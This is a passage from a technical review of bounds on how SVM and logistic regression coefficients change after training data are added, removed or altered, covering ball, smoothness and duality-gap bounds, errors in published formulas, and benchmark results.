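With one feature, the printed test cannot help. Its plane passes through w_C, one end of the interval, so the test keeps either the whole interval or only w_C. Keeping only w_C is correct only if w_new equals w_C, which requires that the losses add no curvature between w_old and w_new.

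With more features, the output looks more plausible. Take three positive points with feature vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.2, 0), again with the squared hinge loss and λ = 1, and remove the last one. The old coefficients are (0.472, 0.400) and retraining gives (0.5, 0.5). The ball limits the first coefficient to 0.396–0.604. The printed segment narrows this range by 63%, to 0.528–0.604, which excludes the true value of 0.5. Its limits for the second coefficient, 0.400 and 0.600, do contain the true value. A user who saw only these limits would have no sign of the mistake, and the segment test would seem a clear improvement on the ball because its ranges are narrower.

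The formulas also show when the printed intervals become narrow. For a single removed point with margin m, the plane discards the centre of the ball exactly when

λm > k‖x‖²,

where k is the steepness of the loss at that margin: 2(1 − m) for the squared hinge loss with m below 1, and 1/(1 + e^m) for the logistic loss. With λ = 1 and feature vectors of length 1, this happens for margins above 0.67 in an L2-SVM and above 0.40 in logistic regression. With λ = 0.01, the threshold in logistic regression rises to about 3.4. Dramatic narrowing is therefore most likely when regularisation is strong and the old classifier already fits the removed point well. A small width in these conditions is no evidence of a better bound unless someone has also checked that the interval contains the retrained coefficient.

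A region without a guarantee can still be useful if it rarely fails. Xiang and colleagues show that the Strong Rule, a popular lasso heuristic, amounts to a test on a ball that may be too small to contain the dual solution, so the rule can discard a feature that belongs in the model, though with low probability. The segment test is harder to justify even as a heuristic, because its plane depends on the wrong points and, with one feature, practically every cut it makes is wrong.

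The preprint's listing shows four versions, from March 2020 to January 2021, and gives no journal reference. The equations discussed here are from the last version, so the revisions did not remove the errors.

### What an exact half-space is worth

With the true gradient at w_C, the half-space and the segment are both valid. But computing that gradient takes a pass through all the data, and a solver starting from w_old could use the same pass to begin retraining.

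The far end of the ball, w_C, is also a poor place to compute an exact plane. By convexity, the slope of the average loss over the new training set cannot decrease along the line from w_old to w_C. Therefore aᵀg is never positive, and an exact plane at w_C always keeps the centre and so at least half of the ball. In both squared-hinge examples above, it cuts off nothing. A point nearer to w_new, such as 0.7 in the two-point example, gives a more useful plane, but choosing one requires some idea of where w_new is.

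The half-space doesn't make full use of an exact gradient, because it relies only on convexity and the new objective is strongly convex. Applying the ball argument at w_C instead of w_old gives a ball that lies entirely inside the half-space. At w_C = 0.7, where the slope is 0.1, this ball runs from 0.6 to 0.7, while the half-space and the original ball together leave 0.547–0.700. Okumura and colleagues prove this version of the ball for approximate solutions, so anyone who has computed the gradient already has a better region than the segment.

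### Half-spaces that need no gradient

The dual problem of a classifier has constraints, much as in the lasso, and Hanada and colleagues (2023) use them in an appendix to tighten a ball. Their problem has one variable per training point, and each variable must stay within the range of slopes the loss can have. They compute one lower limit for a coefficient from the ball and another from the constraints, and keep the higher of the two. The exact minimum over the intersection could be higher still, but would be harder to compute. Xiang and colleagues describe the same trade-off for combinations of lasso tests.

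For L2-regularised logistic regression, the constraints give a simple formula. At the new minimum the gradient is zero, and solving for the j-th coefficient gives

w_new,j = (1/(λn_new)) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢⱼ/(1 + e^(mᵢ)),

where mᵢ is the margin of point i after retraining. Nobody knows these margins without retraining, but each factor 1/(1 + e^(mᵢ)) is between 0 and 1. The coefficient is therefore at most the sum of the positive yᵢxᵢⱼ divided by λn_new, and at least the sum of the negative ones divided by λn_new.

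Suppose a word appears once in each of 20 messages out of 10,000, 15 of those 20 are spam (labelled +1), and λ is 0.01. The word's retrained coefficient must be between −0.05 and 0.15, an interval of width 0.2. If g has length 0.01, the ball gives every coefficient an interval of width 1, so the constraints are much tighter for this word. They usually don't help for a word that appears in half of the messages, because the two limits are 50 apart.

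Both sums can be computed during the original training and stored for each feature. Only the altered points change them, so the update takes on the order of (n_A + n_R)·d operations, the same as for the ball. The squared hinge loss gives weaker constraints because its slope has no upper limit. These constraints determine the sign of a coefficient when yᵢxᵢⱼ has the same sign for every training point that contains the feature. Otherwise, they do not restrict the coefficient.

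## Tighter valid bounds from smoothness, partial retraining and the duality gap

The ball bound assumes only that the new objective's curvature is at least λ. Adding an upper limit on the curvature shrinks the ball by excluding the end at w_old, which corresponds to infinite curvature, and takes almost no extra computation. Partial retraining shrinks the ball further, but each step requires a pass through the data. The duality gap gives another ball that is often larger but also works when g is slow to compute or doesn't exist.

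### An upper limit on curvature

Let s = w_old − w_new. Retraining changes the score of training point i by −xᵢᵀs. Both losses are smooth, so the slope of each loss changes by cᵢ times the change in score, where cᵢ lies between 0 and ν. The constant ν is 2 for the squared hinge loss and 1/4 for the logistic loss. The gradient of the new objective is g at w_old and zero at w_new, so

g = Hs, with H = λI + (1/n_new) Σᵢ cᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ.

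The matrix H is the average curvature of the new objective between the two points. In every direction it is at least λ and at most

L = λ + ν × (the mean of ‖xᵢ‖² over the new training set).

Since H is symmetric, there are d perpendicular directions in which it simply multiplies by a number between λ and L. In each of these directions, the component of s is the component of g divided by that number, so it lies between the components of g/L and g/λ. The product of its differences from these two values is therefore zero or negative. Adding up the products over all d directions gives

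(s − g/L)ᵀ(s − g/λ) ≤ 0.

This inequality describes a ball whose diameter runs from g/L to g/λ. The retrained coefficients therefore lie in the ball with diameter from w_old − g/L to w_old − g/λ, which we can call the smoothness ball. Its radius is (1 − λ/L) times that of the ball bound, and every interval narrows by the same factor. For feature vectors of length 1, the factors are:

| λ | Logistic loss: L | Factor | Squared hinge loss: L | Factor |
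|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 2.1 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 2.01 | 0.995 |

With strong regularisation, the intervals for logistic regression become five times narrower. With weak regularisation, where the ball bound is loosest, smoothness hardly helps.

In the two-point example with λ = 1, removing x = 0.1 leaves one point with x = 1, so L = 3. The interval shrinks from 0.547–0.905 to 0.667–0.905. The retrained coefficient, 0.667, is at the lower end because the curvature between w_old and w_new equals L.

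A smaller valid L gives a smaller ball. We can replace the mean squared length with the largest eigenvalue of the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ, which is never larger and is often much smaller when the feature vectors point in many directions. If the mean squared length is 1 and the eigenvalue is 0.1, the factor for logistic regression with λ = 0.01 falls from 0.96 to 0.71. We only have to compute the eigenvalue once, during the original training. Multiplied by n_old, it limits the curvature of the sum over the old points. Removing points cannot raise that limit, and adding a point raises it by at most ‖x‖², so we can update the limit from the altered points alone and then divide by n_new.

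Unlike the ball bound, the smoothness ball excludes w_old unless g is zero, so it can prove that a coefficient has moved. Take the earlier three-feature example, with λ = 0.1 and g = (0.03, −0.04, 0), and suppose the classifier is a logistic regression on feature vectors of length 1:

| Coefficient | Change allowed by the ball bound | Change allowed by the smoothness ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 to +0.10 | −0.37 to −0.01 |
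| 2 | −0.05 to +0.45 | +0.08 to +0.44 |
| 3 | −0.25 to +0.25 | −0.18 to +0.18 |

Retraining would certainly lower the first coefficient and raise the second. In general, we can prove from the smoothness ball that coefficient j moves if |gⱼ|/‖g‖ is greater than (L − λ)/(L + λ). This threshold is 0.56 here but would be 0.93 with λ = 0.01.

The smoothness ball also shows that w_new is at least ‖g‖/L away from w_old. If this lower bound exceeds the tolerated change, retraining is certainly necessary. The upper bound is still ‖g‖/λ, because the far end of the ball is unchanged.

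No region smaller than the smoothness ball can be derived from w_old, g, λ and L alone. The quadratic Q, used earlier to show that the ball bound cannot shrink, has a largest curvature of λ + ‖r‖²/(rᵀs). This is at most L exactly when the chosen minimum lies in the smoothness ball. A tighter bound therefore requires more information about the data.

### Bounds from an unfinished retraining

Partly retraining the classifier can tighten the bound, because the argument for the ball bound works at any point, not only at w_old. Let ŵ be the solver's current coefficients and ĝ the gradient of the new objective at ŵ. By Theorem 6 of Okumura and colleagues, w_new lies in the ball with centre ŵ − ĝ/(2λ) and radius ‖ĝ‖/(2λ). The interval for a score ηᵀw_new then has width ‖η‖·‖ĝ‖/λ, which falls to zero as the solver converges.

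Gradient-based solvers already compute ĝ at every iteration, so the bound needs no extra pass through the data. In the two-point example, a solver that starts at 0.547 and repeatedly subtracts 0.2 times the slope shrinks the interval from 0.547–0.905 to 0.619–0.762 after one step and 0.648–0.705 after two. Someone who only needs to know whether the new coefficient exceeds 0.75 can stop after the second step, because the whole interval is then below 0.75.

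Okumura and colleagues use the same rule in leave-one-out validation. If the ball bound leaves a point's label undecided, they retrain without that point only until both limits on its score have the same sign. The gradient can temporarily grow during training, so it's worth keeping the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit found so far.

How quickly the interval narrows depends on the solver. A gradient-descent step of size 1/L multiplies the length of the gradient by at most 1 − λ/L, which is also the factor by which the smoothness ball improves on the ball bound. Smoothness therefore narrows the interval as much as one such step is guaranteed to, without a pass through the data. When the factor is 0.96, gradient descent needs 59 steps to guarantee a tenfold narrowing, although solvers that use curvature information generally need far fewer.

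Even if the classifier has to be retrained completely, the bounds can reduce the computation. Hanada and colleagues (2016) point out that an SVM training point can be dropped before retraining if the bounds guarantee that its margin will exceed 1 afterwards, because its loss gradient at the solution is then zero. This also works with the squared hinge loss, as long as the remaining losses keep the weight 1/n_new.

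### A lower limit from the dual problem

The duality-gap bound compares the new objective at w_old with a lower limit on its minimum. To find a lower limit, we choose a number αᵢ for each training point and draw the highest line of slope −αᵢ that never rises above the graph of that point's loss. At score t, the line's height is −αᵢt − ℓᵢ*(−αᵢ), where ℓᵢ* is the convex conjugate of the loss. For the squared hinge loss and a positive point, for example, ℓᵢ*(−α) = α²/4 − α when α ≥ 0.

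Replacing every loss with its line gives a simpler objective that is never higher than the original. It is a quadratic with its minimum at v/λ, where v = (1/n_new) Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ, and the minimum value is

D(α) = −(1/n_new) Σᵢ ℓᵢ*(−αᵢ) − ‖v‖²/(2λ).

For any αᵢ, D(α) is at most the minimum of the new training objective. The dual problem is to maximize D(α) over the αᵢ. For the convex losses considered here, the maximum equals this minimum, and the αᵢ that achieve it are the negatives of the losses' slopes at w_new.

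The duality gap is G = P_new(w) − D(α), for any w and any permitted α. Since the gradient at w_new is zero, strong convexity gives

(λ/2)‖w − w_new‖² ≤ P_new(w) − P_new(w_new) ≤ P_new(w) − D(α) = G.

The retrained coefficients therefore lie within √(2G/λ) of w. This ball is centred on w itself, and every coefficient's interval is 2√(2G/λ) wide.

Rearranging the gap separates it into two parts:

G = (1/n_new) Σᵢ qᵢ + ‖λw − v‖²/(2λ).

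Here qᵢ is the height of the loss above its line at the point's current score. If w = w_old and each line is tangent to the loss at that score, every qᵢ is zero and λw_old − v = g. The gap is then ‖g‖²/(2λ), and the radius is ‖g‖/λ.

This is the earlier ball centred on w_old, which contains the ball bound and has twice its radius. With L2 regularisation, the dual problem does not improve the bound if g is available and the αᵢ are set this way. It is useful when g takes a lot of computation, the loss has a kink, or better αᵢ are available.

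### Updating the gap from the altered entries

At the trained solution the old gap is zero, so the new gap comes entirely from the alteration. Hanada and colleagues (2016) keep w_old and the old αᵢ and recompute only the parts of the gap that change. They store a score tᵢ for each training point and a component vⱼ for each feature, which takes O(n + d) memory.

Changing the entry xᵢⱼ by δ changes tᵢ by δ·w_old,j and vⱼ by δ·αᵢ/n. After any number of such changes, with primes marking the new values, the gap is

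G = (1/n) Σ [ℓᵢ(tᵢ′) − ℓᵢ(tᵢ)] + (1/(2λ)) Σ [(vⱼ′)² − vⱼ²],

where the first sum covers the altered rows and the second the altered features. The number of operations is proportional to the number of altered entries. The same formula therefore handles corrections to single cells, to whole rows and to whole features. The 2018 version of the method, *Efficiently Monitoring Small Data Modification Effect for Large-Scale Learning in Changing Environment*, has the same cost.

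The advantage is greatest when a whole feature changes, for example because someone recalibrates a sensor. Every training point's score then changes, so computing g takes a pass through all the data, about n·d operations, while updating the gap takes only about n operations.

But the lines given by the old αᵢ are no longer tangents at the new scores. With the squared hinge loss, if a point's score changes by Δt on the curved part of the loss, qᵢ is (Δt)², which adds (Δt)²/n to the gap. The radius is proportional to the square root of the gap, so this term contributes an amount to the radius that shrinks only as 1/√n, whereas the radius of the ball bound shrinks as 1/n.

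For example, take 10,000 training points with λ = 0.01 and replace one positive point's feature vector by a perpendicular one, both of length 1. Suppose its old score was 0.5 and its score with the new features is 0:

| Method | Width of each coefficient's interval |
|---|---|
| Gap with the old αᵢ | 0.144 |
| Gap with αᵢ reset to the new slope | 0.045 |
| Ball bound | 0.022 |

Resetting αᵢ changes every vⱼ for which the row has a nonzero entry, so we must read the whole row even if only one entry has changed. If reading the whole row is practical, the ball bound is better still, because we can treat a changed entry as removing one row and adding another.

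The square root also makes the gap bound sensitive to the solver's accuracy. Hanada and colleagues (2023) stop training when the gap is one millionth of the objective. If the objective is 0.3 and λ is 0.01, the remaining gap alone can contribute 0.008 to the radius. By comparison, removing one of 10,000 unit-length points from a logistic regression gives a radius of about 0.01 at most, ignoring the small effect of averaging over one fewer point. The bound remains valid if it includes the remaining gap, but it may be nearly twice as wide as necessary unless the solver runs for longer.

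### Optimising a few variables

Any w and any permitted α give a valid ball, so we can improve the bound by optimising some of the variables and holding the others fixed. Hanada and colleagues (2016) call this partial optimisation. They choose the variables that the alteration is likely to affect most: the αᵢ of altered rows, the coefficients of altered features, or both if the altered entries are scattered. The work is proportional to n times the number of coefficients optimised, or d times the number of αᵢ optimised.

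According to their Theorem 2, every bound becomes strictly tighter unless the optimisation leaves the variables unchanged. The proof shows that the radius shrinks, but optimising coefficients also moves the centre, which can push one limit outwards. Suppose a new feature is added with its coefficient starting at zero, and the objective has curvature 2λ along that coordinate. Optimising only this coefficient reduces the radius by 29% but moves the centre by half the old radius, so the limit on that side moves 21% further from zero. Both intervals are valid, so the tighter lower limit and the tighter upper limit should be kept.

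Optimising αᵢ leaves the centre at w_old, so no limit moves outwards. When the gap is below ‖g‖²/(2λ), it gives a smaller upper limit on the distance between w_old and w_new than the ball bound's ‖g‖/λ. It gives narrower intervals only when it is below a quarter of that value, because the ball bound's radius is half that distance, ‖g‖/(2λ).

How much optimisation helps depends on how many similar points are added. Suppose a fraction q of the new training set consists of identical added points whose feature vector has length 1. Suppose also that g lies along that vector and the loss is the squared hinge. Optimising the added points' αᵢ then reduces the gap to λ/(λ + 2q) of its value with tangent lines, provided the points stay on the curved part of the loss. The resulting intervals are narrower than those of the ball bound if 2q > 3λ. The added points must therefore make up more than 1.5%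 of the data when λ = 0.01, and more than 0.15% when λ = 0.001. For logistic regression, the fraction must be at least eight times as large. With a single added point among 10,000 and λ = 0.01, optimising αᵢ for the squared hinge loss reduces the gap by only 2%.

Removed points have no variables in the new dual problem, so after a pure removal the optimisation must adjust the variables of other points. Partial optimisation is therefore most promising for additions and replacements, when regularisation is weak and many of the new points resemble each other.

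The bounds can also be combined. In the earlier example, with λ = 1 and the squared hinge loss, adding x = 1 to a training set that contains only x = 0.1 raises the coefficient from 0.196 to 0.547.

| Region | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ball bound | 0.196 | 0.902 |
| Smoothness ball | 0.547 | 0.902 |
| Gap ball with tangent lines | −0.510 | 0.902 |
| Gap ball after optimising the added point's α | −0.303 | 0.695 |
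| Smoothness ball and optimised gap ball together | 0.547 | 0.695 |

The gap ball is wider than the ball bound here, even after optimisation, but it lowers the upper limit, which smoothness cannot do. The combined interval is about a fifth as wide as the ball bound's.

### Losses with kinks and penalties without curvature

The gap ball requires strong convexity but not a smooth loss, so it also covers the SVM with the plain hinge loss. With that loss, the ball bound can fail if a program uses the wrong slope at the kink. A poor choice of αᵢ only makes the gap ball larger, as long as αᵢ has a permitted value and the stored vⱼ use the same choice.

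The duality-gap bound can also handle an unpenalised intercept. The dual problem then requires the αᵢ, which are positive for one class and negative for the other, to sum to zero. Removing a point usually makes the sum nonzero and the gap infinite, but adjusting the αᵢ of a few other points within their permitted ranges can bring the sum back to zero. The resulting gap limits how far the penalised coefficients can move, but not how far the intercept can.

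If the loss is smooth, there is a bound for the dual variables as well. The dual objective then has curvature of at least 1/(νn_new), so the optimal α lies within √(2n_new·νG) of the chosen one. With L2 regularisation, the j-th retrained coefficient is the j-th component of v at the optimal α, divided by λ. It therefore lies within

√(2νMⱼG)/λ of vⱼ/λ,

where Mⱼ is the mean squared value of feature j. Unlike the ball bound, this gives different widths to different coefficients, and rare features get the narrowest intervals.

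For the word from the previous section that appears once in each of 20 messages out of 10,000, Mⱼ = 0.002. For logistic regression with λ = 0.01 and tangent lines, the interval is 4.5 times narrower than the gap ball's and 2.2 times narrower than the ball bound's. If g has length 0.01, the interval's width is 0.45, while the constraints on the dual variables give 0.2. If g has length 0.001, the width falls to 0.045 and the constraints no longer help.

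This advantage mostly disappears for scores. The method first bounds each coefficient separately, so the width of the score bound depends on the sum of an item's absolute feature values, ‖x‖₁, instead of its length, ‖x‖. Hanada and colleagues (2023) compare the two bounds for features scaled to a mean square of 1. Their formulas imply that the dual bound is narrower only if λ > ν(‖x‖₁/‖x‖)². For logistic regression and an item with four equal features, this requires λ > 1.

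An L1 penalty, which is κ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, has no curvature, so the gap ball for w doesn't exist. The ball for α does, provided the loss is smooth. If the ball for α guarantees that the j-th component of v stays strictly between −κ and κ, the retrained coefficient is exactly zero. If that component might reach κ, the ball gives no finite upper limit on the coefficient. A crude finite limit is still available because the retrained objective cannot exceed its value at w = 0. For logistic regression, this means that no coefficient is larger than 0.693/κ in absolute value.

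### Errors in the printed formulas

Several of the published dual formulas need correcting. The dual bound on coefficients in the 2016 paper lacks a factor of 1/√n. It is still valid, but with 10,000 points it is a hundred times too wide. The 2023 version has the correct factor.

The appendix of the 2016 paper also gives explicit formulas for an SVM with a smoothed hinge loss. The formula for the lower limit on a coefficient takes the smaller of two candidates where the proof requires the larger, and one of the candidates lacks a factor of 1/λ. As printed, the limit is valid but loose. Changing the minimum to a maximum without adding the missing factor could make the limit invalid for λ below 1.

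The 2023 paper has a different misprint in its list of penalties, which gives the conjugate of the L2 penalty as t²/2. Later appendices give the correct expression, t²/(2λ). With the misprint and λ below 1, the gap at the trained solution is −λ(1 − λ)‖w_old‖²/2 instead of zero. Checking that the gap is zero before any data change would catch this mistake.

### Adding and removing rows and features

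The earlier gap bounds assume that the data matrix keeps its size, so adding a point or a feature requires an empty row or column reserved in advance. *Generalized Low-Rank Update*, the 2023 paper, removes this restriction. Its name refers to the low-rank update, the standard way to compute the exact new solution of ridge regression and other linear estimators when a few rows or columns change. SVMs and logistic regression have no such exact update, so the method gives a region that contains the new solution.

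For removed rows, the method keeps the αᵢ of the remaining points. For added rows, it sets αᵢ to the negative slope of the loss at w_old. This takes on the order of d operations per altered row. With L2 regularisation and a smooth loss, these choices amount to using tangent lines throughout, so the radius is exactly ‖g‖/λ. For altered rows, the bound Okumura and colleagues published in 2015 is therefore twice as tight as this later one and takes about the same amount of computation. The leave-one-out results mentioned at the beginning used the wider ball, so the tighter ball could only have reduced the number of retrainings.

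For features, the extension offers more. When feature j is removed, the method deletes its coefficient and keeps the other coefficients and all the αᵢ. The components of v for the remaining features still equal λ times their coefficients, so the gap comes only from the changed scores. Since smoothness limits the height of a loss above its tangent, the radius is at most

|w_old,j|·√(νMⱼ/λ).

For logistic regression with Mⱼ = 1, this bound is half the size of the deleted coefficient when λ = 1 and five times its size when λ = 0.01. Removing a feature whose coefficient is zero changes nothing.

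When a feature is added, the method gives it the coefficient vⱼ/λ, computed from the old αᵢ. Setting the coefficient to zero is simpler and leaves the scores unchanged. The only nonzero component of g is then −vⱼ, which takes about n operations to compute, so the ball bound applies directly, with a diameter of |vⱼ|/λ. With logistic loss, Mⱼ = 1 and λ = 0.01, using vⱼ/λ can make the gap up to 25 times as large as using zero. With λ = 1 instead, it makes the gap at most a quarter as large, so the better choice depends on λ.

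Hanada and colleagues (2023) use the bound for removed features to speed up stepwise feature elimination, which repeatedly drops the feature whose removal gives the fewest errors on a separate validation set. Normally, each step requires one retraining per remaining feature. They first compute a lower limit on the number of validation errors for every possible removal, by counting the items that the retrained classifier would certainly get wrong. They then retrain for the candidates in order of increasing limit. They stop once the next limit is no lower than the best actual error count so far, because no remaining candidate can do better.

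When they do have to retrain for leave-one-out validation, they stop early if possible. For a removed item x and unfinished coefficients ŵ, the sign of the retrained score is certain once

G < λ(xᵀŵ)²/(2‖x‖²).

This is the gap version of the stopping rule proposed by Okumura and colleagues. It also works for losses without a gradient, as long as the solver provides values of α.

### Replacing the whole training set

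The gap bound does not require the alteration to be small. *Generalized Kernel Inducing Points by Duality Gap for Dataset Distillation* (2025) applies it to dataset distillation, which replaces all of a large training set with a small synthetic one that should produce nearly the same model. The synthetic points could be improved by repeatedly adjusting them, retraining and comparing the result with the original model, but each round would require a training run.

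An earlier method, Kernel Inducing Points, avoids the inner training run by using a formula for the retrained model, but the formula exists only for squared error. The 2025 method instead adjusts the synthetic points to minimise the synthetic problem's duality gap at the original model, so it can also use logistic and hinge losses. If this gap is G, the distance between the original model and the one trained on the synthetic points is at most √(2G/λ). The paper's objective sums the losses instead of averaging them, which changes the scale of λ but not the argument.

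Each αᵢ is again minus the slope of the i-th loss at the original model. For smooth losses, the gap is therefore ‖g‖²/(2λ), where g is now the gradient of the synthetic objective at the original model. Minimising the gap means searching for a small data set on which the original model is already almost optimal. Once the synthetic points are fixed, the ball bound applies to them too, and halves the width of the intervals for the model's scores without any change to the method.

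The same paper mentions related uses of the gap in coreset selection, which aims to keep a small subset of the real data that works well even if the data distribution shifts. There the bound guides the choice of data, so a loose bound can still be useful if it ranks the candidates well. Deciding whether an existing classifier needs retraining is more demanding, because the result depends on the actual width of the intervals.

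## Measured tightness and computing time

In published experiments, computing the ball bound is typically a hundred or more times faster than retraining. When up to 1% of the points in a large data set change at random, the resulting intervals determine more than 96% of test labels. The bound performs much worse on small data sets. Almost all of the evidence comes from random alterations, on which the bound performs far better than on deliberate ones.

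Okumura and colleagues tested the ball bound in 2015. Hanada and colleagues (2016) and Hanada and colleagues (2023) tested the duality-gap bound.

| Experiment | Loss | Training points | Alterations | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball bound, widths and labels | Logistic | 32,561 to over 8 million | 0.01% to 1% of the points | 0.01 to 1 |
| Ball bound, leave-one-out | Logistic, squared hinge | 208 to 16,100 | One removal at a time | 2⁻²⁰ to 1 |
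| Gap bound (2016) | Smoothed hinge | 16,000 to 6.7 million | 1 to 100 rows or features, or 1 to 10,000 single entries | 0.001 to 1 |
| Gap bound (2023), leave-one-out and feature elimination | Logistic | 200 to 6,000 | One removal at a time | 2⁻¹⁰ to 1 |
| Gap bound (2023), labels | Logistic | 1,000 to 4.9 million | 1 to 10 points or features | Several values |

Zhou and colleagues also measured the ball bound for both losses and for ratios from 0.01% to 10%. Their tables contain misprints. Some of the C labels contradict the text, and two entries seem to be off by a factor of ten, so no conclusion should depend on a single entry. The segment test uses a wrong cutting plane, so its bound is not valid, and the widths they published for it are not evidence that the test is tighter.

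### Widths on four data sets

Okumura and colleagues computed coefficient intervals for logistic regression on four benchmark data sets. They repeated each setting 30 times, apparently with a new random choice of altered points. The table gives the average interval width in thousandths, first for a modification ratio of 0.01% and then for 1%. Each figure applies to every coefficient of a classifier.

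| Data set | Points | Features | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | 32,561 | 123 | 5.68 to 66.3 | 0.755 to 6.49 | 0.0749 to 0.747 |
| ijcnn | 49,990 | 22 | 1.31 to 15.6 | 0.186 to 2.09 | 0.0209 to 0.250 |
| cod-rna | 59,535 | 8 | 2.00 to 22.7 | 0.214 to 2.34 | 0.0193 to 0.221 |
| kdd2010 | over 8 million | over 20 million | 0.298 to 2.98 | 0.0656 to 0.650 | 0.0091 to 0.0912 |

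On kdd2010 with λ = 0.01, for example, the width grows from 0.000298 to 0.00298 as the ratio rises from 0.01% to 1%.

When only a few points change, individual widths can differ a lot from the average. A ratio of 0.01% means about three points in a9a, and the spread between repeats at λ = 0.01 is 58% of the average width. In kdd2010 the same ratio means more than 800 points, and the spread is only 3%. Someone who deletes three particular records from a small data set should therefore compute the bound for those records rather than rely on a published average.

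### Square-root growth with the number of altered points

Altering a hundred times as many points made the intervals only 8.6 to 12 times as wide across all four data sets and all three values of λ, because random gradients partly cancel.

Call a point's loss gradient at w_old plus λw_old its contribution, so that g is the sum of the added points' contributions minus that of the removed points, divided by n_new. Because w_old minimises the old objective, the contributions of the old training points average exactly zero. Randomly chosen contributions therefore point in different directions, and if their typical length is s, the sum of k of them has a length of about s√k. The width of each coefficient's interval is then roughly

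s√k/(λn).

Altering ten times as many points should widen the intervals by a factor of √10, or about 3.16. On kdd2010 with λ = 0.01, the width grows 3.17-fold when the ratio of altered points rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, and 3.15-fold when it rises from 0.1% to 1%. Most of the growth factors on the smaller data sets are slightly higher, probably because the average length of a sum of three to six very unequal contributions is slightly less than s√k.

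Okumura and colleagues do not report how many of the altered points they added and how many they removed. For random points, the square-root rule should hold for any split, because the expected contribution of a removed point is zero and that of an added point from the same source is nearly zero.

The rule fails when the contributions point in the same direction, and an adversary can choose points that make this happen. On kdd2010, a ratio of 1% is about 84,000 points. If their contributions all pointed in the same direction and had the same typical length, the intervals would be about 290 times as wide as for random points, or 0.86 instead of 0.003 at λ = 0.01.

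In the logistic regression results of Zhou and colleagues, the width of the ball grows almost in proportion to the ratio, which is surprising if the altered points were a random sample. The altered points may have differed systematically from the rest, for instance because they came mainly from one class, or the program may have contained an error. The average loss gradient of the old points is −λw_old, so the contributions average zero only because the term λw_old cancels it. A program that omits this term when the numbers of additions and removals differ, or that gives the removed gradients the wrong sign, produces a g with a part that grows linearly. The printed derivation of the segment test contains such a sign error, but it is unclear whether the code for the ball shared it.

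### Why the ratio alone does not determine the width

In a second experiment, Okumura and colleagues fixed the number of altered points at 0.1% of the full training set and varied the size of the old training set from 10% to 99% of the full set. According to the formula s√k/(λn), the width should be inversely proportional to n. With λ = 0.01, the width fell by a factor of 9.5 to 9.9 on the four data sets as n grew by a factor of 9.9.

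The two experiments together show how much the size of the data set matters at a given ratio. With the old training set cut to a tenth, the fixed number of altered points amounts to a ratio of 1%, which also occurs in the first experiment at full size:

| Data set | Width at a tenth of full size | Width at full size | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | 0.192 | 0.0663 | 2.9 |
| ijcnn | 0.0507 | 0.0156 | 3.3 |
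| cod-rna | 0.0655 | 0.0227 | 2.9 |
| kdd2010 | 0.00934 | 0.00298 | 3.1 |

All the quotients are close to √10, so at a fixed ratio of random changes, the width shrinks with the square root of the number of training points. A ratio of 1% is a mild change for a data set of eight million points but a fairly serious one for three thousand. This advantage of large data sets also depends on cancellation, because if all the contributions are aligned, k and n grow together and the width at a given ratio does not shrink.

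### Stronger regularisation and smaller coefficients

Every width in the first table falls as λ rises, but usually less than in proportion to 1/λ. At a ratio of 0.1%, raising λ 100-fold, from 0.01 to 1, makes the intervals 76 times narrower on a9a and 32 times narrower on kdd2010. Each width is ‖g‖/λ, and over this range ‖g‖ grows by about a third on a9a and triples on kdd2010. Stronger regularisation makes the classifier fit the training points less closely, so their loss gradients become longer.

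Stronger regularisation shrinks the coefficients as well as the intervals, so a narrower interval is not necessarily more informative. An interval of width 0.01 is very informative for a coefficient of 1 but almost useless for one of 0.005. Okumura and colleagues report only absolute widths.

A small example shows the effect. Take a logistic regression with one feature that equals 1 for all 100 training points, of which 75 are positive and 25 negative. Now relabel one positive point as negative. For the logistic loss, relabelling a point changes the sum of the loss gradients by exactly the length of its feature vector, here 1, whatever the coefficients are. So g = 0.01 for every λ:

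| λ | Old coefficient | Width of the interval | Width relative to the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 1 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.01 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.0244 | 0.001 | 4.1% |

The relative width falls sevenfold as λ rises from 0.01 to 0.1. Raising λ from 1 to 10 cuts the absolute width tenfold but hardly changes the relative width, which no value of λ can bring below 4%.

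The same pattern holds with many features. Since λw_old is minus the average loss gradient, the width divided by the length of w_old equals the length of g divided by the length of the average loss gradient. Very strong regularisation pushes all scores towards zero, where every logistic gradient is half as long as its feature vector, so neither length then depends on λ.

With weak regularisation, the relative width depends on whether a linear classifier can separate the two classes. If none can, the average loss gradient approaches zero as λ falls but the individual gradients do not, so the relative width grows roughly as 1/λ. If the classes are separable, all the loss gradients shrink together, so the relative width for removing a typical point depends much less on λ.

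The values of λ in different experiments are not directly comparable, because multiplying all features by a constant t has the same effect on the classifier's scores as dividing λ by t². Hanada and colleagues scaled every feature vector to length 1 in their 2016 experiments. The widths that Okumura and colleagues measured on kdd2010 at λ = 1 imply a typical contribution of length 2.6 or more, and a logistic gradient is never longer than its feature vector, so their vectors must have been longer than 1. Their λ = 0.01 on kdd2010 therefore corresponds to roughly 0.0014 or less for vectors of length 1, which makes their narrow intervals there more impressive than λ = 0.01 suggests.

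### Labels the bounds decide

The share of undecided test labels avoids the problem of scale, because a label depends only on the sign of the score. Okumura and colleagues measured this share on the same four data sets, with test sets of 16,281 items for a9a, 91,701 for ijcnn, 271,617 for cod-rna and over half a million for kdd2010. The table gives the percentage of undecided labels at ratios of 0.01% and 1%.

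| Data set | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | 0.37 to 3.46 | 0.06 to 0.50 | 0 to 0 |
| ijcnn | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 |
| cod-rna | 0.027 to 0.139 | 0 to less than 0.001 | 0.013 to 0.015 |
| kdd2010 | 0.013 to 0.133 | 0.0036 to 0.0097 | 0.0075 to 0.0094 |

For λ = 0.01, the percentages on a9a and kdd2010 roughly triple with every tenfold increase in the ratio, as the widths do. An item is undecided if its score at the centre of the ball is within half the interval's width of zero. When the interval is narrow and scores are spread evenly around zero, the number of undecided items is proportional to the width.

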